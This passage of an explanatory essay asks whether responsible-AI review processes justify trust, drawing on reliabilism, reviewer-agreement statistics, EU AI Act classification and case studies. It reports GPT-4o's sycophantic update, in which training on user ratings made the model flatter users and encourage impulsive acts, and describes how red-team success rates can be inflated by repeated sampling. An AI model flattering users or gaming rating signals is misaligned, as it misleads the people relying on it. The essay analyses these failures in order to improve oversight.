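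Shared parts also make a clean record less informative. A year without incidents is decent evidence that the current filter has no flaw that shows up quickly, but little evidence about the next filter. If the company has used five filters and none had a serious flaw, the relevant number of trials is five, and the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that the sixth is flawed is 45 per cent. Nobody would believe the chance is that high, but the company's confidence has to come from what it knows about the filter, because the thousands of clean releases contribute very little.

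Microsoft uses several layers of defence partly to avoid depending on any one of them. For example, to protect products from instructions hidden in outside content, it combines filters, limits on what an agent can access, and spotlighting, a technique that helps a model distinguish trusted from untrusted text. Two layers that each miss 1 per cent of attacks would together miss one in 10,000 if their misses were unrelated. But if both miss the same unfamiliar kind of attack, the second layer adds no protection against it. Similarly, a shared test can miss the same flaw for every team that uses it.

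### When does a good process justify trust in its result?

Inferring that a product is safe because a good process produced it closely resembles a philosophical theory called process reliabilism. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Alvin Goldman (1979) proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. He was trying to explain why people ordinarily count some beliefs as justified and others as not. Seeing and remembering usually lead to true beliefs, while wishful thinking and guessing often lead to false ones.

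Reliabilism fits a responsible-AI process well. When a reviewer approves the electricity chatbot, the reviewer believes it is safe enough. According to reliabilism, that belief is justified if the review is the kind of process that usually judges safety correctly. The reviewer does not need to know why the underlying model produces each answer, which nobody fully understands.

But even reliabilism, which rests justification entirely on good processes, does not offer a guarantee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), a reliable process must produce a high proportion of true beliefs, well above half but not necessarily 100 per cent. A justified belief can therefore be false, and the reviewer might be fully justified in approving a chatbot that goes on to hurt somebody.

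Reliabilists also disagree about whether reliability is a frequency, meaning how often a process has actually been right, or a propensity, meaning how often it would be right in a range of possible cases. A customer deciding whether to trust a company's next product needs to know the propensity, but the company's clean record is evidence about the frequency. A process can have a perfect record because the difficult case has not come up yet.

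A well-known objection to reliabilism applies to companies. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a man whose clairvoyance is perfectly reliable but who has no evidence that he has it. One day Norman comes to believe that the US president is in New York, and he is right. Most people feel that his belief is still unjustified, because from his point of view it is just a hunch. A company whose review process works very well, but which has never measured whether it works, is in the same position. Its approvals may be correct, but it has not given anyone a good reason to rely on them.

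### Which process, and which past products?

A deeper difficulty is that every approval belongs to many kinds of process. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, illustrate this with Smith, who looks out of her window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple near the house. This act of looking happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only types of process have success rates, and Smith's act belongs to countless types, including seeing, recognising a tree from the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid object, since window glass is solid. People are good at recognising maples from their leaves but usually hopeless at identifying trees behind solid objects, so a reliabilist has to decide which type counts.

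The approval of the electricity chatbot raises the same question because it belongs to several types. It was made under the company's process, it was for a chatbot, and the reviewer may never have reviewed a product with memory. Approvals under the process might be right 99.9 per cent of the time, but approvals by such reviewers only 90 per cent. Until somebody settles which type matters, we can't use the process's reliability to decide exactly how confident to be in this chatbot.

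Processes in the same everyday category can be adequate for one task and inadequate for another. Conee and Feldman point out that a quick glance is enough to know that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has. Similarly, a short review might be ample for a tool that summarises meetings but quite inadequate for a medical chatbot, even if both reviews follow the same form.

Conee and Feldman require any solution to follow a general principle, because otherwise people can choose the type after they know the answer. They compare this with saying a horse won a race because it was "the suitable type" of horse, then using the list of winners to work out which types were suitable. Similarly, after an incident, a manager can almost always find a description that separates the failed product from the rest, such as "first-generation agents", and declare the process reliable for everything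 else.

They also rule out definitions that assume the conclusion. If the only two types of process are forming beliefs on adequate evidence and forming them on inadequate evidence, the theory will give sensible verdicts, but reliability will play no part in explaining them. A company does the same thing if it claims that every product that passes a proper review is safe, then concludes after each incident that the review can't have been a proper one. No incident could refute that claim, and it doesn't help anyone decide before launch whether a review was good enough.

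Conee and Feldman considered the prospects for solving the generality problem "worse than bleak", but that verdict concerns a theory meant to cover all justified beliefs. A company only needs a sensible way to use its past products to estimate the risk of a new one. It still faces a statistical version of the same difficulty, the reference class problem. To estimate the chance of a single event, a person has to treat it as a member of some class of similar events, and the estimate depends on which class is chosen.

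Suppose the software company is about to release its first health agent, which can book appointments and order repeat prescriptions. The company checks its record of serious failures, which is again invented for illustration.

| Past releases | Number | Serious failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 2,500 | 10 | 0.4% |
| Health products | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Agents | 300 | 6 | 2% |
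| Products by the same team | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Health agents | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

The new product belongs to all five classes, but the class that fits it best has no data. The other four give failure rates from zero to 2 per cent. The lowest comes from the team's record of 50 clean releases, which by the rule of three is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6 per cent. Narrower classes are generally more relevant but contain less evidence, and arithmetic alone can't determine the best compromise. Here the figure for agents seems the safest starting point, because the agent's power to take actions is probably its most dangerous feature. That choice is a judgement about how the product could cause harm, and it depends on knowing the product.

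The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects every informative theory of probability, including those that do not define probability as a frequency. He proposed treating all probabilities as conditional. A product then has one chance of failure given that it is an agent and another given that it is a health product, and neither is the one true chance. This removes the apparent contradiction between the rows of the table but, as Hájek accepted, leaves open which probability should guide a decision.

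A company with many releases can make some progress by testing the rival estimates. If one analyst predicts that 2 per cent of health agents will fail and another predicts 0.5 per cent, the company can release some and count the failures. But this is slow when failures are rare. Even if the true rate is 2 per cent, there is a 13 per cent chance that none of the first 100 health agents will fail. The company would also be learning which estimate is right from failures that affect real people.

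### The reliabilists' replies

One reliabilist reply limits which situations count. Conee and Feldman adopt, for the sake of argument, the philosopher William Alston's definition that a process is reliable if it would produce a high proportion of truths over a wide range of situations that people typically encounter. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI, counting a system as reliable if it usually gives adequate results across the kinds of cases in which people use it. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) likewise links the chance that a user forms a true belief to the system's accuracy over "the relevant set of situations".

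This reply works fairly well for an established product, since the company can look at how people use it, but less well before release. The team that built the rural electricity chatbot, for example, did not know how often its customers would ask about power cuts or what words they would use. A company has to guess, in part, which situations will matter for a new product, and a standard process can produce a very accurate score for the wrong situations.

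The most developed reply for AI is computational reliabilism. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose. Since people often can't inspect how an algorithm reaches its outputs, they have to judge its reliability from outside, using what Durán calls reliability indicators. These come in three types:

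- technical performance, such as error rates, data handling and tests on unfamiliar data;
- scientific practice, such as the use of expert knowledge and of well-supported concepts;
- social scrutiny, such as debate, replication and acceptance or rejection by other researchers.

Many steps in a responsible-AI process would qualify as indicators. Trial conversations measure technical performance, the clinicians who rated Copilot Health supplied expert knowledge, and outside red teamers provide some of the scrutiny. Computational reliabilism is therefore a reasonable defence of such processes. A company can have good reason to trust a product it can't fully explain if it has gathered the right indicators.

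Durán uses a 2016 study by the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang to show why one type of indicator is not enough. They trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photos to sort faces into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a common measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. As a sensible precaution, they also retrained the network with randomly assigned labels to check that it was not just memorising the photos, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, as it should have. But criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and nothing in the technical results justified the belief that a face can reveal it. Durán distinguishes between the accuracy of a result and the correct execution of a procedure. More rounds of the same technical tests would not have exposed the problem, because the mistake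 was in what Wu and Zhang were trying to measure.

Durán also states that no set of indicators can guarantee the reliability of all algorithms, and that the theory does not aim to provide "absolute assurances". Researchers can't simply transfer a validation technique from one algorithm to another without discussing whether it suits the new algorithm, its data and its purpose. An algorithm may also be reliable only locally. Durán's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. IBM presented it as a success in the United States, though critics found many of the claims exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement.

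These limits are a particular problem for a fixed process. If the right indicators depend on the product and the setting, a company that applies the same tests and pass marks everywhere will have good grounds for trusting only some of its products, and the completed forms won't show which ones. Microsoft's practice of adding requirements for particular scenarios fits Durán's theory better. But the more the company adapts the tests to each product, the less it can learn about a new product from the record of earlier ones.

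Critics also doubt that the theory explains enough. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises three problems, including how justification passes from the indicators to the system and whether anyone can judge an artefact's reliability while ignoring its internal features. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) shares Durán's view that transparency is the wrong standard, but puts more weight on explaining how each component of an assessment confers reliability. It also calls for establishing the boundaries of a system's reliability alongside its performance. Durán deliberately leaves open how indicators confer reliability.

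A company that trusts its process needs to answer that question for each important step. The 2,000 trial conversations make the electricity chatbot safer only if they resemble what customers will write during a power cut, and if somebody acts on the failures. The file records that the team ran the conversations, but a reviewer has to know something about power cuts and the people who live through them to judge whether the conversations were realistic.

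## Do different teams following the same steps reach the same judgement?

Another reviewer, given the same file on the electricity chatbot, might decide that the trial conversations were not realistic. To find out how often this happens, a company has to have two reviewers assess the same products independently and compare their decisions. Checking that every team completed its steps won't reveal these disagreements. Companies seldom publish such comparisons, but researchers have run them on parts of the process, such as classifying risks and labelling unsafe outputs. They usually find that people agree more often than they would by chance, but much less than you would expect from a repeatable process.

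### How to measure agreement

Suppose two reviewers at the software company read the same 100 product files, and each either approves a product or sends it back for changes.

| | Reviewer B approves | Reviewer B sends back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A approves | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Reviewer A sends back | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 88 products, which sounds impressive. But each approves nine files in ten, so they would often agree even if they decided at random. By chance, both would approve 81 per cent of the files (0.9 × 0.9) and both would send back 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1), which makes 82 per cent agreement. Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of agreement between two assessors, corrects for this:

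κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. On a widely used scale, 0.33 is "fair" and anything above about 0.6 is "substantial". If each reviewer had sent back half of the files and they had still agreed on 88, kappa would be 0.76. In the table, B approved six of the ten products that A sent back, and the lower kappa reflects this real problem.

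Kappa can also exaggerate disagreement. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether comments in peer reviews were correct. They agreed on 84.7 per cent of comments by human reviewers, yet kappa was only 0.12. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently, was 0.81. When nearly every item falls into one category, a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. A company should therefore publish the full table of reviewers' judgements and look hardest at the products that only one reviewer would have stopped.

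### Sorting AI systems by risk

The European Union's AI Act is a useful test because the legal duties for a system depend on its risk class. Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, asked 16 people working in AI-related fields to sort eight systems into the four classes of the draft Act. Each person sorted four systems using only the legal text and the other four using a decision tree, a fixed series of up to 12 questions that leads to a class. Half of the systems were obvious cases mentioned in the draft, and half were cases that earlier researchers had found difficult.

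| | Legal text only | With decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, obvious systems | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| Agreement, obvious systems | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Agreement, difficult systems | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa but allows for more than two assessors. With the tree, people agreed more about the obvious systems and less about the difficult ones, where agreement fell almost to chance. The study is small, and the gain in accuracy comes from two extra correct answers out of 32, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But the pattern is plausible. Everyone starts with the same question, whether the system could significantly harm fundamental rights and EU values, and for a difficult system most of the disagreement is about how to answer it.

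Sometimes assessors lack the facts they need to classify a product. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) sorted 106 business systems under the draft law and could not determine the risk class of 40 per cent. After the law was final, appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* classified 628 German startups by their riskiest product and still had to leave out 69. The class often depends on where a customer uses the product. Software that predicts when a machine will need repair may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine, which is critical infrastructure. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines with examples from various sectors, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). These examples should help most with products that resemble them.

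In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four assessors sorted 87 of the Act's requirements by type. They agreed more on requirements about documentation (kappa 0.73) than on those about risks specific to AI (0.61).

### Listing harms and labelling outputs

Before anyone can rate a risk, somebody has to think of it and others have to accept that it counts. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) had groups of three people check AI-generated lists of the risks and benefits of 138 uses of AI. Their agreement was 0.25 on the risks, 0.23 on the proposed safeguards and 0.47 on the benefits, where 1 is perfect agreement. They accepted 93 per cent of the risks as correct, and the score for risks may be low partly because such lopsided ratings can lower this measure, as they also do kappa, even when people mostly agree.

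Some disagreements are about what counts as harm. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that helps people designing AI applications by suggesting harms their products might cause. One suggestion was that pupils without access to a maths tutoring app might feel left behind. Some participants thought this was crucial, while others argued that a product can't harm people who don't use it. Two teams with those views would fill in the same impact assessment very differently.

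People agree more often when the question is narrow and they have a written rule. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test, ten people judged each item against a specific rule. Their individual answers matched the test's own labels 81.6 per cent of the time, but only 72.6 per cent for AI responses deliberately placed near the boundary between safe and unsafe. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reports a better result for two professionals who used a written protocol to label the actions of AI agents operating phones. They agreed 85 per cent of the time even on the 40 borderline cases in the sample, with a kappa of 0.75, although with so few cases the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.91.

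A company can probably get different teams to agree on whether a reply contradicts the supplier's documents. It should expect much less agreement on whether a chatbot is safe enough for people who depend on a ventilator, which is closer to what a release reviewer has to decide.

### Red-team scores that don't compare

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that they got the product to fulfil. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Microsoft researchers, shows that two such rates can easily measure different things. In one published comparison, a new method of attack succeeded on 89 per cent of requests and an older one on 31 per cent. But the testers had generated 392 responses to each request with the new method and picked the most promising, while they generated only one with the older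 method.

If a single attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98

Two teams could therefore attack the same product in the same way and report success rates of 1 per cent and 98 per cent, even though both had carried out the step "run a red team and record the success rate". In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent an older Llama model 160 supposedly harmful requests, 50 times each, with no clever wording. At a setting that makes its answers more random, the model complied at least once with 83 per cent of the requests.

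The requests can be faulty too, and a team using that set of 160 would mark down a product for being helpful. The set included a question about tips for using adult dating apps, which a company's rules would be unlikely to forbid a chatbot to answer. The researchers also judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests about political activities.

Red teaming is still useful. If a tester gets the electricity chatbot to reveal another customer's account, the company has learned something important, however many attempts it took. But a reviewer who compares the team's success rate with another product's, or with a fixed pass mark, can be misled if they don't know how each team counted.

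### What happens when two committees review the same work

The largest experiments on repeated review come from academic publishing, so they are only an analogy. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice sent a random tenth of its submitted papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by the organisers, describes the first experiment, which covered 170 papers in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, reports the second, in 2021.

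In 2021 the two committees made different decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35 per cent, which gives a kappa of about 0.35. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2014 results were similar. In 2021 the committees reached opposite unanimous decisions on 24 papers, so a company can't assume that a decision is reliable just because everyone in the review meeting agreed.

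AI release reviews are probably more consistent than conference paper reviews. Release reviewers check products against written requirements and can ask for changes, whereas conference committees judge scientific merit and accept about a quarter of papers.

In the same experiment, NeurIPS reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review, which is closer to a product team referring a release for a deeper review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees agreed on about 96 per cent of all papers, because most raised no concern, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.11. If a company's referrals worked like that, a product's chance of a deeper review would depend heavily on who read the file.

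### When a team classifies its own product

In many companies, a product's own team answers the questions that set the level of review before any reviewer sees the product, as with Microsoft's routing questions. The AI Act similarly requires the companies that supply and use AI systems to classify them, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, tested self-classification with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. The researchers watched the first 11 people use an online questionnaire based on the Act. On questions about prohibited uses, several people based their answers on how somebody might misuse the product instead of on its intended purpose, which often led to the wrong class. Others struggled with "safety component", which the Act defines differently from EU machinery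 law, so an engineer who knows the machinery definition could misclassify a product without noticing. Of the ten who answered a follow-up survey, half felt confident using the tool alone.

The other 67 people used an improved version of the tool without being observed, and 21 of them reported trouble with particular questions. The tool offered contact details for an expert, but only six people opened them. Schnitzer and colleagues did not have two people classify the same product, so their study shows where self-classification goes wrong but not how often coworkers would disagree.

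These were honest mistakes, but teams also have an interest in the answer. appliedAI Institute cites an estimate that complying with the Act's high-risk rules would cost a firm of 50 people €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for one product. A team that is late for a launch therefore has a reason to interpret an ambiguous question in a way that avoids the high-risk class. Other teams may do the opposite. In 2023 appliedAI expected companies in doubt to choose the high-risk class to protect themselves. Two teams with similar products may therefore get different levels of review because one is in a hurry and the other has a cautious lawyer.

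Understated risk is harder to catch than overstated risk, because the product then skips the closer review. A company can estimate how often this happens by having someone independent answer the questions again for a random sample of lightly reviewed products. If that person moves 10 of 100 sampled products to the stricter route, then about 200 of 2,000 lightly reviewed releases probably belonged there, assuming that person is right.

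### Automated review

Companies have started to automate parts of the review. In May 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Until then, people had carried out almost all of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews. According to the documents, the company would soon automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. TechRound reported that under the new procedure, engineers fill in an online form and an AI model gives an instant verdict. A change that the model rated low-risk could reach users within hours.

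Meta disputed this account. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," an executive said, according to IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. PYMNTS's *Meta Deploys AI to Accelerate and Enhance Risk Review During Product Development* reports that Meta later described a system in which AI pre-fills documents, finds the relevant requirements and helps staff scan proposals. The company says this strengthens human judgement and does not replace it. Whether that is true depends on how often reviewers change the drafts. If they change one in five, they are clearly making decisions, but if they change one in a thousand, the software is making most of them in practice.

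Automation does offer more consistency. A program that applies fixed rules gives the same answer to the same form every time. A language model's answers can vary, but a company can reduce the variation by fixing the model version, the instructions and the settings. The verdicts may still depend on which model the company chose. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of AI models gave conflicting safety labels to 10 to 20 per cent of samples, even when both models came from the same family. The researchers expected human assessors to disagree more.

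A program that always gives the same verdict on the same case also repeats its mistakes, which is a form of the correlated failure described earlier. appliedAI Institute had five AI models vote on the risk class of each startup's products, and two people then checked the results. The models' class matched the final one for 89.6 per cent of the 559 startups that could be classified. The true figure may be lower, because the checkers saw the models' answer before deciding. Of the 58 errors, 57 were too strict, including 49 low-risk startups that the models called high-risk, whereas errors by different human reviewers might have partly cancelled out.

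Experts found too little information to assign a risk class to 14 of the 138 uses, and the model behind *Atlas of AI Risks* classified all 14 as low-risk. This bias is worse than excessive caution, which is fairly harmless in a safety review. A company that used such a model to decide how much review each release gets would give the lightest review to the products it knew least about.

AI models that grade test conversations can also make two equally safe products look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems succeed exactly half of the time, and the AI judge grades 80 per cent of the responses correctly on both. Suppose there are 100 attacks on each:

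| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that really succeeded | 50 | 50 |
| Successes that the judge spotted | 38 | 45 |
| Failures that the judge counted as successes | 8 | 15 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

With a pass mark of 50 per cent, A would pass and B would fail. The difference comes entirely from the judge, which misses more successes on A and raises more false alarms on B. Chouldechova and colleagues cite real tests in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of one Claude model for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, so a company has to compare the judge's grades with human ones for each product, and count missed successes and false alarms separately.

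Human grades are an unreliable standard when people disagree. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that disagreement among people was the strongest predictor of how poorly AI labels matched human labels. AI labelling is therefore least dependable on contentious cases, where a company would most want help.

### Mistakes and differences in values

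Suppose one reviewer of the electricity chatbot approves it because she missed the page about customers on ventilators. When a colleague shows her the page, she changes her mind. Better files, training or a checklist would make this kind of error rarer.

Now suppose both reviewers have read everything. One wants every caller who mentions medical equipment to go to a human agent. The other objects that this would create a two-hour queue in a big storm, and that most callers would be safer with an instant answer. They may disagree partly about facts the company can test, such as the length of the queue. But they could agree on every number and still differ on how much extra risk to a few customers is acceptable for the sake of faster help for the rest, and more training won't settle that disagreement.

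Many of the disagreements Hanif and colleagues recorded were of this second kind. For example, one system detected when lorry drivers were tired and played a sound to keep them going. Some participants wanted to prohibit it as a violation of human dignity, while others saw a benefit to drivers and employers and classed it as high-risk. Several participants with a background in ethics tended to classify every system as prohibited.

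Judgements can also vary with political outlook. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), people labelled social media posts about US elections. How often they chose "speculation" varied with their ideology, but how often they chose "satire" did not differ notably between supporters of different parties.

Expertise doesn't remove such differences. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that qualified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI responses about mental health were appropriate. The paper warns against merging conflicting labels into a single "true" one where safety is at stake, because the disagreement may reflect real ambiguity. If two psychiatrists call a reply acceptable and a third calls it dangerous, a majority vote labels it acceptable and discards the third psychiatrist's warning.

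A company can still keep its decisions consistent by setting a rule in advance, such as sending every mention of medical equipment to a human agent, regardless of the queue. Someone with authority over the product should choose the rule openly, after hearing from customers who use ventilators, because otherwise whichever reviewer opens the file will make the choice.

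## How can a product pass every step and still cause harm?

Two reviewers can agree completely about a product that later harms someone. Their tests may leave out the harm that matters, or they may both apply a bad rule. They may have tested the model under conditions that differ from those in the finished product, or asked a question only once when the answer varies between tries. Two pieces of software that each work properly can also create a problem that neither handles when they are combined.

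Each of these problems has at least one documented case, but cases chosen because they failed cannot show how often processes fail. For every release that makes the news, hundreds may have caused no trouble, and others may have caused trouble that nobody traced to the product. The cases are more useful for working out how a fault got past the checks, and whether better checks would have stopped it or the company could only have found it after release.

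### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its replies could also fuel anger, encourage impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. Such agreement could be dangerous for someone who has decided to stop taking prescribed medicine, even though it is harmless when someone wants praise for a poem.

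OpenAI had checked the update in several ways. Automated tests measured its maths, coding and conversation skills. Safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mainly with malicious users but also covered questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff chatted with the model to see whether anything felt wrong. A small number of users also tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at how they rated and used it. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like it.

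None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The trial with users was misleading. For the update, OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that this change and others, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company then judged the update partly by the same kind of rating, so making the model too agreeable could raise its score.

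Some of the expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the good scores instead. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that this had been a mistake. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about another day. OpenAI does not report how many people followed bad advice in the meantime.

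Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to stopping launches over behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability, even if the scores look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. If both changes had already been in place, OpenAI would probably have caught this fault before release, because staff knew about the risk and some testers had noticed the symptoms.

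Acting on testers' impressions can delay good updates. Suppose a company prepares 20 updates, one of them harmful, and testers feel uneasy about the harmful one and four of the good ones. A rule that holds back every update that worries a tester would delay four good updates to stop the harmful one. That seems reasonable if each delay lasts a week, but managers in a hurry to launch will remember the four false alarms.

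The next unlisted harm is a harder problem. OpenAI accepts that its tests won't catch everything and that real use reveals subtler faults. It also hadn't fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. So a list of harms can go out of date when people start using the same product differently. Here, monitoring exposed the problem within days, probably because so many people use ChatGPT and the change was so obvious. A company would notice a problem much later if its product had few users or the harm built up over months.

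### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 the news agency Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products, including the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story, the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", although it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could also make up a story about a real person, as long as it added that the story was untrue.

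According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved these rules, and so had its chief ethicist.

Under Meta's standards, a contractor who marked a flirtatious reply to a child as acceptable was doing the job correctly. A second contractor would probably have agreed, and the company could have recorded a high kappa, a measure of agreement between raters. An AI model grading conversations against the same standards would have passed the reply too. Written rules help people reach the same decision, so here they would have made the harm more consistent.

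Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the examples after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said that Meta's policies already prohibited content that sexualises children, and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had pointed out, and it declined to share the updated document.

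If Stone was right about the existing policy, Meta had two contradictory sets of rules, and somebody could have found the contradiction by reading them side by side. In a letter to the company, US senator Edward Markey pointed out another contradiction. Meta purportedly bars children from its platforms, yet the standards repeatedly used imaginary chats with children as examples.

Later in August, another Meta spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and described the new measures as "interim changes", according to The Decoder (2025). Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reports that contractors had new guidelines by September, which Business Insider obtained. These guidelines banned advice about intimacy for minors, as well as romantic roleplay if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one, according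 to TechBriefly (2025).

In January 2026 Meta went further and announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it built a version for them, Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Meta halts teen access to AI characters*. A company representative presented the pause as part of delivering parental controls promised in October, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. The pause also suggests that Meta did not think better wording was enough.

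Another approval step of the same kind would probably not have helped, because three departments and an ethicist had already approved the rules. Anyone who read the relevant page could see the flaw, and Meta removed the passages the same month Reuters asked about them. A better process would have given the draft to people outside the company, such as child protection specialists, and given somebody the power to reject a rule on their advice.

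*Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, a news report carried by LexisNexis, describes internal documents that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit against Meta. According to the documents, safety staff had warned that the company's chatbot companions were capable of sexual interactions, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved access for minors. The filing presents only one side's case. Reuters had separately reported, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams, that Zuckerberg complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. If the filing is accurate, Meta's staff identified the risk and the failure was the decision that followed, which a longer list of risks would not have prevented.

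Monitoring after release would have helped only if the people doing it had defined harm independently of the 200-page standards. An employee who judged real conversations by those standards would have recorded a flirtatious chat with a child as normal. The early warnings came from outsiders who had never used the standards. The Wall Street Journal reported on sexual roleplay with teenagers, and the campaign group ParentsTogether Action issued a warning in April 2025, four months before the Reuters story.

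### One model, several products

Even with sensible rules and thorough tests, a company can learn little about a product if it tests only the model inside it. This was the central issue in the dispute over chatbots' answers to voters in 2026.

Before the US midterm elections in November, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on voting logistics. In October, 14 per cent of the answers were wrong or out of date, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each chatbot gave the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7 per cent.

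Mistakes like these can keep people from voting. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that registration deadlines, postal ballot procedures and polling places vary by state, county and even precinct, and change with each election. A voter who gets last year's answer, or another state's, can miss a deadline or go to the wrong polling place.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded that part of the test had used its developer interface, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software, and that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. The explanation is plausible because many election safeguards are in the product, not the model. In 2024, for example, Anthropic added a note to Claude's standing instructions about when its training data ended, to make clearer which events it might not know about. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026*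 (2026) describes a ChatGPT feature that provides registration rules and polling places from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles them with election officials. A developer who builds a different chatbot on the same model would presumably have to arrange something similar.

The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on Claude's web interface. If so, the missing safeguards explain little of the error rate. But results described as "comparable" could still differ meaningfully, and Anthropic's explanation, qualified with "may", is not a finding either. Asking the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and publishing the two error rates could settle the matter. Without such a test, the case does not prove that voters were safer with one version of Claude than with the other.

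It does show that a company's test can measure something quite different from the harm that voters care about. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had tested its models with more than 600 prompts about the midterms and counted how often they searched the web. Opus 4.7 searched 92 per cent of the time, leaving about 50 prompts where it didn't, and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95 per cent of the time. The company concluded from these rates that users were consistently getting up-to-date information. The nonprofit instead counted wrong answers, which a chatbot can give even after searching, for example if it finds a county web page from 2024 and confidently gives the voter an old deadline.

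Testers had faced the same difficulty in January 2024, when about 50 election officials, researchers and others tried five models through their developer interfaces and rated half of the answers inaccurate. One model's answer was that Californians could vote by text message, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. The organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots, but argued that other AI services depend on the interfaces.

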